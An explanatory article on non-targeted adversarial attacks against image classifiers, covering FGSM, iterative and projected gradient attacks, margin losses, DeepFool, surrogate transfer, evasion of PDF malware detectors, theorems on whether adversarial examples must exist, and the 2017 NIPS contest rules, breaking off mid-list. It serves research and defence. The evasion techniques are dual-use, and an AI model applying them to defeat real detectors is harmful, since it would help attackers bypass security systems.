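# Non-targeted adversarial attacks on machine learning classifiers: how they are made, scored and tested

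## What a non-targeted attack is

A non-targeted adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine learning classifier's input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, no matter which one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. Most research on either kind concerns programs that label photographs, where an attack usually makes faint changes to the colours of many pixels. In 2017 Google Brain, a Google research group, held a public contest in non-targeted attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports on that contest and sets out much of the field's working vocabulary. Many other papers use the term "untargeted" instead.

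### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers and outputs one label. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 entries, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. The classifier puts these numbers through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Training adjusts the constants in that chain, called parameters, until the classifier labels a large set of examples correctly. The chain produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible class. A model trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this research, typically has 1,000 logits.

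A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, the probability of that class is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. For example, a toy model might have three classes: Norfolk terrier, Norwich terrier (a very similar dog) and ostrich. Logits of 4, 3 and −2 become probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. The model's label for an input x, written f(x), is the class with the highest probability, here Norfolk terrier.

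The loss measures how badly the model does on one labelled example. It is usually cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true label. If p is 0.73, the loss is 0.31; if p is 0.02, it is 3.9. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that can vary, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly. During training, developers compute the slopes for the parameters and adjust the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, uses the same software to compute the slopes for the 150,528 pixel values, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

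### Where the idea came from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a model misclassify it. The unchanged original is called the clean image. Kurakin and colleagues use the term even when the model still classifies the changed input correctly, which is why researchers can report a model's accuracy "on adversarial examples".

The idea is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early cases to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues on spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method that expresses the attacker's goal as a mathematical objective and uses gradients to optimize it.

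Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), a group from computer security, studied detectors with only two answers, legitimate or malicious, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. (The work dates from 2013; 2017 is the year of the online copy.) Such a detector gives each file a score and flags it if the score is zero or above. The attacker starts with a malicious file and looks for the version with the lowest score within a set distance of the original. A score just below zero would escape detection, but the defender could then catch the file by lowering the threshold slightly.

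Biggio and colleagues' main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each described by how often certain keywords occur in it. Removing keywords tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attack could only add them. Against a linear detector whose workings the attacker knew, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection. Neural networks were much harder to evade at first, because their score was so flat far from the decision boundary that the gradient could not guide the attack. The attack could make progress again once the researchers added a term that pulled each sample towards known legitimate files.

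The other group worked on image recognition and coined the name "adversarial examples". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned the then mostly tacit assumption that a network which labels a photograph correctly will also label all nearly identical photographs correctly. For every network and sample they tried, they found a barely distinguishable image that the network got wrong. They also altered randomly chosen pictures, and AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled every altered picture they displayed "ostrich". *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey of the field, uses a dog labelled as an ostrich as its illustration.

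Random noise harms a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half of the time when noise made the images hardly readable. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to these attacks, although people often see the vulnerability as a flaw of deep networks in particular. The 2013 measurements support this. To make a linear classifier get every digit wrong, Szegedy and colleagues had to distort the images by 0.062 on average, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A network with two hidden layers required 0.058. Another linear classifier, trained with a very strong penalty on large parameters, required 0.14, but it also got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong, against 7.4% for the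 first linear classifier.

### Any wrong label, or one wrong label

Write x for the clean image, y for its true label and x' for the attacked image. The non-targeted goal is:

find x' such that ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ y.

Here ‖x' − x‖ is the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation limit, the largest change the rules allow. In a targeted attack, the second condition becomes f(x') = t, where t is a wrong label chosen in advance.

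*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats every attack, targeted or non-targeted, as aimed at a set of labels. The set has one label in a targeted attack and 999 in a non-targeted attack on an ImageNet model, which is every label except the true one. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the two goals are the same. For example, getting a malicious file misclassified means getting it classified as legitimate. Biggio and colleagues worked with two classes, so they did not need the distinction. Szegedy and colleagues did need it, and they formally defined the targeted problem as finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Solving that problem for each wrong label and keeping the smallest change would solve the non-targeted version.

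The non-targeted goal is never harder to achieve than the targeted one, since any image classified as the chosen wrong label is also misclassified. This difference affects how researchers test attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) allow 10 steps of computation for a non-targeted attack and 300 for a targeted one.

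The official wording is a little loose about the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks. In the 2025 edition of NIST's report, Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" for attacks that alter the inputs of a finished model. They first define it as changing a sample's classification to any class the attacker chooses, which is the targeted goal, and distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks only later, under methods. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks by taking actions. Until NIST finalizes it, the 2025 edition is the finished reference for these terms.

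Most non-targeted attacks pursue the goal indirectly. Wang and colleagues define the attack as a search for the image with the highest loss within the limit. A high loss usually means the classifier is wrong, but not always. The table uses invented probabilities for the toy model. The true label is Norfolk terrier, and the targeted attacker wants "ostrich".

| Image | Norfolk terrier | Norwich terrier | Ostrich | Loss | Non-targeted success | Targeted success |
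|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.31 | n/a | n/a |
| Slips to the other terrier | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.80 | yes | no |
| Confidence spreads out | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | no | no |
| Becomes an ostrich | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 3.91 | yes | yes |

A non-targeted attack succeeds only if the model's final label is wrong. Spreading the model's confidence over all three classes raises the loss more than making it mistake the Norfolk terrier for another terrier does, but spreading the confidence fails because Norfolk terrier still has the highest probability.

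The usual summary of many such trials is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the target model misclassifies. In the formula that Wang and colleagues give, an image adds 1 if f(x') ≠ y and 0 otherwise, and the rate is the average. The formula does not measure how wrong the label is, so confusing two terriers, as many people would, counts as much as labelling a car "ostrich". A success rate of 60% on ImageNet could therefore consist mostly of absurd errors or mostly of confusions between similar breeds. This problem does not arise for a two-class malware detector, because the only possible error on a malicious file is to label it benign, which is the harmful error.

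The formula also counts mistakes that the model would have made without an attack. If a test set includes clean images that the target already gets wrong, an attack that leaves every image unchanged will still score above zero. Wang and colleagues partly address this by defining a "benign sample" as a clean input that a network classifies correctly. But another network may misclassify the same image, so the error rate on clean images should be reported with any success rate.

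### How much the attacker may change

Without a limit on the change, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could swap the terrier for a photograph of a car. The limit is a proxy for the judgement that the true label still applies after the change. A digit experiment by Biggio and colleagues shows why that judgement is needed. They altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier took it for a "7", capping the total change in grey level at about 2.5% of the maximum the image could hold. The plain attack produced a picture that did not look much like a 7. When they added a term that pulled the image towards genuine 7s, the result resembled a blend of both digits, and it was no longer obvious that "3" was the right label.

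Two common measures of an attack's size are L∞ distance, the largest change to any single value, and L2 distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Wang and colleagues use an L∞ limit of ε = 16/255, which they describe as common practice. This limit lets the attacker shift all 150,528 values at once, each by up to 6.3% of the full range, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. If every value moves by the full 16 steps, the L2 distance is about 24 on the 0-to-1 scale. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of only 1, but an L∞ distance about sixteen times the limit. L∞ therefore favours small changes across the whole picture, while L2 allows large changes in a few places.

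Researchers also differ in whether they fix the limit or search for the smallest change that works. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change, and their average distortion across 64 AlexNet images was about 0.0065. That is under two of the 255 steps per colour value, assuming they averaged as they did for digits. Kurakin and colleagues note that this search is slow, and that the changes are so slight that rounding each pixel to a whole number can sometimes erase them. An attacker with a fixed limit of 16/255 has no reason to keep changes smaller than that, and may use changes nearly ten times as large as Szegedy's. Searches for the smallest change produce distances and fixed-limit attacks produce success rates, and neither can be converted into the other without further tests.

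The description so far assumes a digital attack, in which the attacker gives the model exact pixel values, for instance by uploading a file. In a physical attack, the model receives its input through a camera or microphone, and the angle, distance and lighting distort the changes the attacker calculated.

### What the attacker may know

Kurakin and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the white-box case, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers have that much access, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study this case is to find out how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. They also put adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, in the white-box category.

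In the black-box case with queries, the attacker cannot inspect the model but can submit inputs and see its outputs. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the logits or the model's confidence in each class, and so can tell whether a small change helped even when the label stays the same. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the label and has to search along the boundary between right and wrong answers.

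In the black-box case without queries, the attacker has to submit finished images without first testing them on the target. Anyone attacking an unknown entry in the 2017 contest was in this position. Such attacks can still work because an adversarial example made on one model tends to fool others, a tendency that both 2013 papers found and that is now called transfer. Attackers can train or download a surrogate model (some papers say "substitute"), compute an attack on it with full access, and try the result on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues also recognise "gray-box" cases between full access and black-box access, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

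Biggio and colleagues trained their surrogates on only 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as the target detectors had trained on, and labelled those files by querying the target. When the attacks were not also steered towards legitimate files, they evaded the detectors only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. The attacker also knew the target's classifier type and which keywords it counted, so the surrogate started out close to the target.

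Szegedy and colleagues put transfer to a harder test in their digit experiments. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data and made adversarial examples for one of them. The other misclassified 5.9% of these, not far above its 2.1% error on clean images. When they enlarged the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced an error of only 2.7%. A minimal change moves an image only just past the first network's boundary, so another network with a slightly different boundary can be expected to classify most of these images correctly. Transfer seems to need some margin past the boundary, which a fixed limit like 16/255 allows and a search for the smallest change removes. Kurakin and colleagues report that transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models,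 the data and other factors.

A defence is a classifier that its developers have built or modified to stay correct on adversarial examples. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples while the model is learning and train it on them with their true labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form of this on digits and got test error below 1.2%, where a network of that size otherwise reached 1.6%, or about 1.3% with a standard technique called dropout. They measured these errors on clean digits, so the results show that the extra examples helped ordinary learning, but not whether the network became harder to attack. Vassilev and colleagues now count adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proven resilient, though it requires heavy computation and usually loses some accuracy on clean data. Kurakin and colleagues also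 warned that a model trained this way tends to overfit to the specific attack used in training and may do worse against a different one.

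## What the mathematics shows about finding an attack

Most white-box non-targeted attacks use the gradient of the loss to change the whole image. They differ mainly in how often they recompute the gradient and which loss they use.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest of these attacks is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss near the clean image as a linear function. Let J(x) be the loss, gᵢ its slope for value i, and ηᵢ the change to that value. For small changes,

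J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ.

An L∞ limit lets the attacker choose each ηᵢ separately, anywhere from −ε to +ε. The product gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. Under this approximation the best attack is

x' = x + ε · sign(g),

and the predicted gain in loss is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. The attacker computes the gradient once, moves every value up or down by ε, and clips anything that leaves the range from 0 to 1.

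The gain grows with the number of values, although no single value moves by more than ε. Some ImageNet models take photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, or 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. If the slopes average 0.001 in size and ε is 16/255, each value adds only about 0.00006 to the loss on average, but together they add 16.8. Random noise that moves every value up or down by ε barely changes the loss, because the contributions mostly cancel. If all the slopes were 0.001 in size, the noise would typically change the loss by about 0.03, which is smaller by a factor of about 518, the square root of 268,203.

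For a linear classifier with two classes, no change within the limit does more damage than FGSM's. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* demonstrates this with a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. That limit is large, but people can still read the digits, which are almost pure black and white. Against a neural network trained on all ten digits, FGSM with the same limit caused 89.4% error. Training that network with random noise of the same size still left the error at 86% to 90%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

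Deep networks are not linear, so FGSM is only an estimate for them. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for limits from 2 to 32 of the 255 steps. If the loss were linear, a perturbation sixteen times as large would increase it sixteen times as much. The nearly flat error rate suggests that slopes measured at the clean image do not predict the loss well further away.

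Researchers have also disagreed about whether linearity explains the vulnerability. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but proposed an alternative. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly by counting the pieces along a line from the clean image. There were significantly more pieces in the FGSM direction than in a random direction, which the paper takes as a refutation. The count alone may not settle the question, because crossing many pieces does little harm to the attack if their slopes are similar, and FGSM only needs most of the slopes' signs to stay correct.

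### Why any wrong label costs less

A small linear model shows what a non-targeted attacker gains by accepting any wrong label. The model has two input values and three classes: the true class and two rivals, A and B. The true class scores 0.2 higher than A and 0.5 higher than B. A's weights (the numbers by which the model multiplies the inputs) differ from the true class's by 2.0 and 0.5, which sum to 2.5. B's differ by 0.5 and −1.5, whose absolute values sum to 2.0.

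By the same argument as for FGSM, a change of size ε can narrow the gap to a rival by at most ε times the sum of these absolute differences. A can overtake only if ε exceeds 0.2/2.5 = 0.08, and B only if ε exceeds 0.5/2.0 = 0.25. If ε is limited to 0.1, a non-targeted attack succeeds and an attack targeted at B fails.

A non-targeted attacker needs only the smallest perturbation that produces any wrong label, and an ImageNet model has 999 wrong labels to choose from. Geometrically, the images that a model gives one label form a region with many boundaries. The non-targeted attacker can cross the nearest boundary, while the targeted attacker has to reach one particular region, which may lie behind others. In the example, 0.25 is only a lower bound on the ε needed to reach B, because the attacker must also keep A's score below B's. With these weights, that takes an ε of about 0.28.

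When images have many pixels, an attack that forces a chosen label may require only modestly more change than one that forces any error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this for L2 distance. It assumes that the model gives every class at least a share V₀ of the space of possible images, and that no image class is packed too densely into a small part of that space. An extra distance of √(ln(1/V₀)/π) is then enough to extend the usual guarantee for non-targeted attacks to any chosen label. For V₀ = 1/1000 the extra distance is about 1.5, however many pixels there are. By comparison, an L∞ limit of 16/255 on 268,203 values allows an L2 distance of 32. However, real photographs probably break the density assumption, and in the experiments targeted attacks still needed roughly two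 to four times the mean squared change of non-targeted ones on average.

### Taking many small steps

Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), also called the basic iterative method, recomputes the slopes as it goes. Starting from the clean image, it repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ))),

where ∇J is the gradient and α is a step smaller than ε. After every step, the clip returns each value to within ε of its clean value and to the range from 0 to 1. Take a limit of 16 colour steps and an α of 2. A value whose slope keeps its sign reaches the limit after eight rounds and stays there, while a value whose slope changes sign turns back. Because the method uses only the sign, it moves at full speed even where the slopes are small. Kurakin and colleagues describe a few dozen rounds as a good compromise between FGSM, which is cheap but often fails, and slower searches for the smallest change. Several leading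 contest programs added momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients into each step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) differs from I-FGSM only in starting from a random point within the limit instead of from the clean image. Kurakin and colleagues call the name confusing because I-FGSM follows the gradient and returns to the allowed range in the same way. The random start matters because the loss can have many separate peaks. The clean image may sit on a flat patch, or on a slope that leads to a low peak where the label does not change. An attacker can run PGD from several starting points and keep any image that the model gets wrong.

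Aiming at particular labels can also help an attacker who does not care which wrong label the classifier gives. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run a separate search towards each of the nine most probable wrong classes. They use the target only to guide the search, and count any misclassification as a success, even if it is into a different wrong class.

### When a higher loss leaves the label unchanged

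All of these methods can raise the loss as intended and still fail. The table shows how this can happen in the two-input model above by giving the effect of two possible changes within a limit of 0.1.

| Change to the two values | Lead over A | Lead over B | Loss | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.89 | true class |
| +0.1 and −0.1 (FGSM) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.99 | true class |
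| +0.1 and +0.1 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.96 | A |

FGSM finds the change that gives the highest loss within the limit, but the label stays the same. The other change succeeds with a lower loss. Cross-entropy counts progress towards every wrong class, weighted by that class's current probability, so FGSM uses part of the allowed change to move towards B, which is too far behind to become the predicted label. More rounds would not help here, because FGSM has already reached the maximum loss.

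A margin loss avoids this because the only wrong class it includes is the one with the highest logit. For a non-targeted attack, the loss is the true class's logit minus that logit, and it is negative exactly when the model is wrong. In the example, an attacker who lowers this loss works only on A and finds the successful change in the last row.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made this kind of loss popular with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), where they compared seven candidate functions for targeted attacks. Adapted to the non-targeted goal, their L2 attack minimises

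‖x' − x‖² + c · max(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j, −κ),

where z_y is the true class's logit. The constant c sets how much a wrong label matters compared with a small change. In the targeted tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1; with c above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes were larger than necessary. The constant κ sets how far past the boundary the attack should push. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, with κ = 0 any slight further change may restore the original label. Once the image is far enough past the boundary, the second term stops changing and the search only makes the change smaller, an advantage that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out.

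The margin loss also helps when the model gives the true class a probability very close to 1. The slopes of cross-entropy shrink in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that probability. In a two-class model, a lead of 20 between the logits multiplies the slopes by about two billionths, and for larger leads the computer eventually rounds them to zero. FGSM then has no signs to use, although an adversarial example may be close by. The logits themselves change at a much steadier rate. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) calls the vanishing of the slopes the zero loss phenomenon and measured its effect on two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image when it used logits, but with probabilities or cross-entropy it succeeded on 88.6% of images for one network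 and 93.4% for the other.

But the rival with the highest score may not be the nearest. Suppose A's weight differences summed to only 0.5. A would still trail by 0.2, but it would need an ε of 0.4 to overtake, while B would still need about 0.25. An attack using the margin loss would start by moving the input toward A.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2015, takes both the gap and the steepness into account. It works as follows:

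1. For every rival class, compute how far its logit trails the current label's, and how the slopes of the two logits differ.
2. Divide the gap by the L2 size of the slope difference. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that rival.
3. Choose the rival with the smallest estimate and move straight towards its boundary, just far enough to reach it.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new image. At the end, enlarge the total change slightly so that the image lands on the far side.

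In the original two-input model, the estimated distance is 0.097 to A's boundary and 0.316 to B's. A's is closer, so DeepFool changes the two values by 0.094 and 0.024 and reaches it in one step. A deep network's boundaries curve, so DeepFool usually takes several steps and may miss the nearest point. It doesn't need a target class, unlike the search that Szegedy and colleagues used.

Some attacks fail because of the defence. Kurakin and colleagues describe "gradient masking", in which a model's gradients become zero or misleading while its decision boundaries stay roughly where they were. The errors remain, and an attack computed on a surrogate model can often find them. An attack that fails because of masked gradients looks the same as one that fails because the model is robust.

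### Whether adversarial examples must exist

A failed attack could mean either that the search was poor or that no adversarial example exists. Several groups have tried to prove that one always exists, using a fact about high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to any equator one draws. Nearly every point on the sphere is therefore a short distance from any set that covers half of the sphere.

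Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this on an artificial task in which a model has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 around the same centre. They trained a small neural network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet a version of PGD still found points that the network misclassified. These were certainly errors, because the attack kept each point on its own sphere and so left its true label unchanged. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, while among 10,000 random points on that sphere the closest pair were 1.25 apart.

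Their theorem relates the two observations. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share μ left in its upper tail. In 500 dimensions an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Ten thousand times fewer errors buys only twice the distance. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this bound, whatever their design.

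The theorem applies only to models that make some errors, and a model can avoid errors on this task. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose form suits spheres, on unlimited data, it reached a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the same design again made no errors on 20 million test samples, but most of its 500 internal coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples. In response, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another way to solve the task. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 apart, and points on the outer sphere are further apart. A classifier can therefore tell the spheres apart by checking which training points lie within a distance slightly above √2 of a new point, and a small change to the new point does not affect the result. This does not contradict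 the theorem, because such a classifier makes almost no errors.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the requirement that the model make errors. They assume that a classifier gives every possible input a label, that it gives the class in question at most half of the space, and that the class is not too concentrated. Their proof for the sphere has three steps:

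1. The inputs that receive some other label cover at least half of the sphere, so nearly every point lies within a short distance ε of them.
2. The "safe" points, which are correctly classified and more than ε from any other label, must fit into the small remainder.
3. If the class is at most V times as dense anywhere as an even spread would be, the safe share of the class is at most V times the size of that remainder.

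A random member of the class is therefore misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least 1 − V√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2). For a class spread evenly over a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 99.6%.

Each value in a photograph runs from 0 to 1, so photographs are points in a cube, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result there. For L2 distance, the probability that a random member of a class is misclassified or lies within ε of a point with another label is at least 1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class. (The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent; Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the proof to correct it.) A class spread evenly through the cube has U = 1, so at least 99.3% of its members are misclassified or lie within a distance of 1 of such a point. For comparison, opposite corners of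 a cube with 268,203 dimensions are 518 apart.

For L∞ distance, which the 2017 contest used, the same formula guarantees very little. At ε = 16/255 it gives a negative probability even for an evenly spread class. Shafahi and colleagues can construct sets that behave almost as badly as the formula allows, so they say this is not just a weakness of their proof. A tighter version of the bound helps mainly with classes that take up a tiny share of the cube.

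The theorem for the cube applies to any rule that assigns labels, including a careful person's judgement. If photographs met its assumptions, most of them would be a tiny distance from an image that a person would label differently. Such small changes do not generally alter how people label a photograph, so photographs presumably break one of the assumptions.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, start from this conflict and conclude that the density assumption fails. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its members in a tiny part of the space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. This condition is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same tiny part. If the classes occupy separate parts with a gap of more than 2ε between them, a robust classifier exists, which gives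 each part, and everything within ε of it, the right label. They also construct a class, packed into a small cap of the sphere, for which Shafahi's bound does not guarantee any adversarial examples and a flat boundary is robust. Their proof does not provide a general method for finding a robust classifier.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real images are packed this tightly. They drew the smallest box they could around each class in three collections (photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures) and measured how its volume changed with resolution. If the volume is e^(−λn), a larger λ means tighter packing. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. With values like these, Shafahi's bound for the cube falls far below zero. The measurement is rough. They had only 300 photographs of each kind of seed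 and made 100 altered copies of each photograph to get enough points, so the boxes may well be smaller than the true classes. They also could not test whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

So the best-known proof that attacks are inevitable probably does not apply to photographs, but attacks still got easier as resolution rose. The same team trained 192 networks on these collections at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. For food, the typical change per colour value fell from about 4.5 steps out of 255 to about 1.9. The total L2 distance grew from about 2.0 to 5.2, but it was spread over 39 times as many values.

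More pixels do not necessarily make a task harder to defend. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness per pixel stays the same. Adversarially trained networks followed this pattern, but ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits because of how they were trained. CIFAR-10 photographs were far more vulnerable than digits enlarged to nearly the same number of values, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety within each class. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of neural networks causes the trend they found.

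Other theorems make assumptions about the model or how it learns. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for a common type of image network when its parameters are random, and cites earlier proofs for trained networks with two layers. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) discusses a 2021 result by Bubeck and Sellke, which implies that a model with only about as many parameters as training examples cannot fit its data without reacting sharply to small changes in its input. That result also relies on an assumption about how the data are spread out. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) doubts that the geometry of spheres alone explains practical attacks. It describes learning problems where a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, but the broad family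 of methods that learn only from averages over the data cannot find it efficiently.

### From existence to a working attack

None of these theorems gives the smallest ε that would fool a particular network on a particular photograph, and a real network can be much less robust than the geometry permits. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59. A real network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of 1.3. It could have been about five times as robust at a similar error rate, so something other than its error rate made it fragile.

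A model can have many errors close to an input that a given attack method cannot find efficiently. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a theory around the distinction between errors that exist and errors that a method can find. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Every practical attack therefore gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that causes an error. For some models, a mathematical certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no change up to a certain size alters the label.

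Upper limits on robustness keep falling as attacks improve. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, combines two automatic versions of PGD with a search for small changes and a query attack. Scionis and colleagues assembled rival sets of attacks and tested them on 13 defences they had not used to choose the attacks. Measured over the whole range of perturbation sizes, their largest set came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known results on 12 of the 13 defences for L2 distance and on 10 for L∞. They also found that the ranking of defences depends on the perturbation size allowed. On CIFAR-10, varying the L2 limit moved 17 of 20 defences by at least five places.

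An attacker who cannot see the model takes the gradient from a surrogate, so there is also a risk that an image that fools the surrogate won't fool the model. The existence theorems may guarantee that both models have errors near the same photograph, but not that the errors are in the same place.

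## The 2017 contest: rules, scoring and results

Entrants in the 2017 contest had to rely on surrogate models because they could not inspect or query the defences their attacks would face. Google Brain organised the contest for NIPS (now NeurIPS), a large annual machine learning conference that was holding competitions for the first time. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track*, the conference accepted five of the 23 proposals it received.

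### Why the organisers wanted independent teams

Researchers usually measure a machine learning model's error on a test set that resembles the data it will later be used on. This does not work for adversarial examples, because attackers choose the inputs and may choose ones that nobody has thought of yet. As a result, Kurakin and colleagues explain, it can be unclear whether a new attack succeeds because it is strong or because the researcher who proposed it made a poor copy of the defence, and whether a new defence holds because it is robust or because nobody has tried the right attack.

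A mathematical proof of robustness would remove the doubt, but deep networks are hard to analyse. The organisers saw a contest as a middle option between a proof and the inventor's own test of a defence. It is less conclusive than a proof, but closer to a real attack than the inventor's test, because attackers and defenders want to beat each other.

### Three tracks and 6,000 new photographs

The contest had separate tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran. A non-targeted attack program received images and a perturbation limit, and returned altered images. Google Brain's *NIPS 2017*, the page for the development images, describes the classifier under attack as "generally unknown". A targeted attack program also received a wrong label to aim for on each image. A defence program received images and returned labels.

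The attack programs did not receive the true labels, although most of them tried to raise a loss that depends on those labels. Sangxia Huang, who competed alone as team Sangxia, used a classifier's prediction in place of the true label.

The organisers wanted a task that was hard but familiar, so that teams could adapt existing classifiers. They also wanted images that no team could have trained on. They therefore collected new photographs that fitted ImageNet's classes, labelled them with a ready-made ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 of these images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final.

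Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. If it ran over, the organisers stopped it and gave it the next batch. The time limit was meant to control computing costs, but it also restricted how many rounds and surrogates an attack could use. Several teams came close to the limit. The third-placed non-targeted attack took 497 seconds on a typical batch.

The contest opened in July 2017 and had three optional development rounds, with deadlines on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September. Only the final round, with a deadline of 1 October, decided the winners. Defences improved quickly between the first round and the final. A network trained on adversarial examples from several other models won the first defence round. In the final, the organisers' best baseline was a network of the same kind, and it ranked 56th.

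### How the organisers ran the final

Teams uploaded their programs through Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. The organisers ran them on 100 virtual machines, each program sealed off from the outside world. The evaluation went as follows:

1. Split the 5,000 images into 50 batches of 100. For each batch, draw ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.
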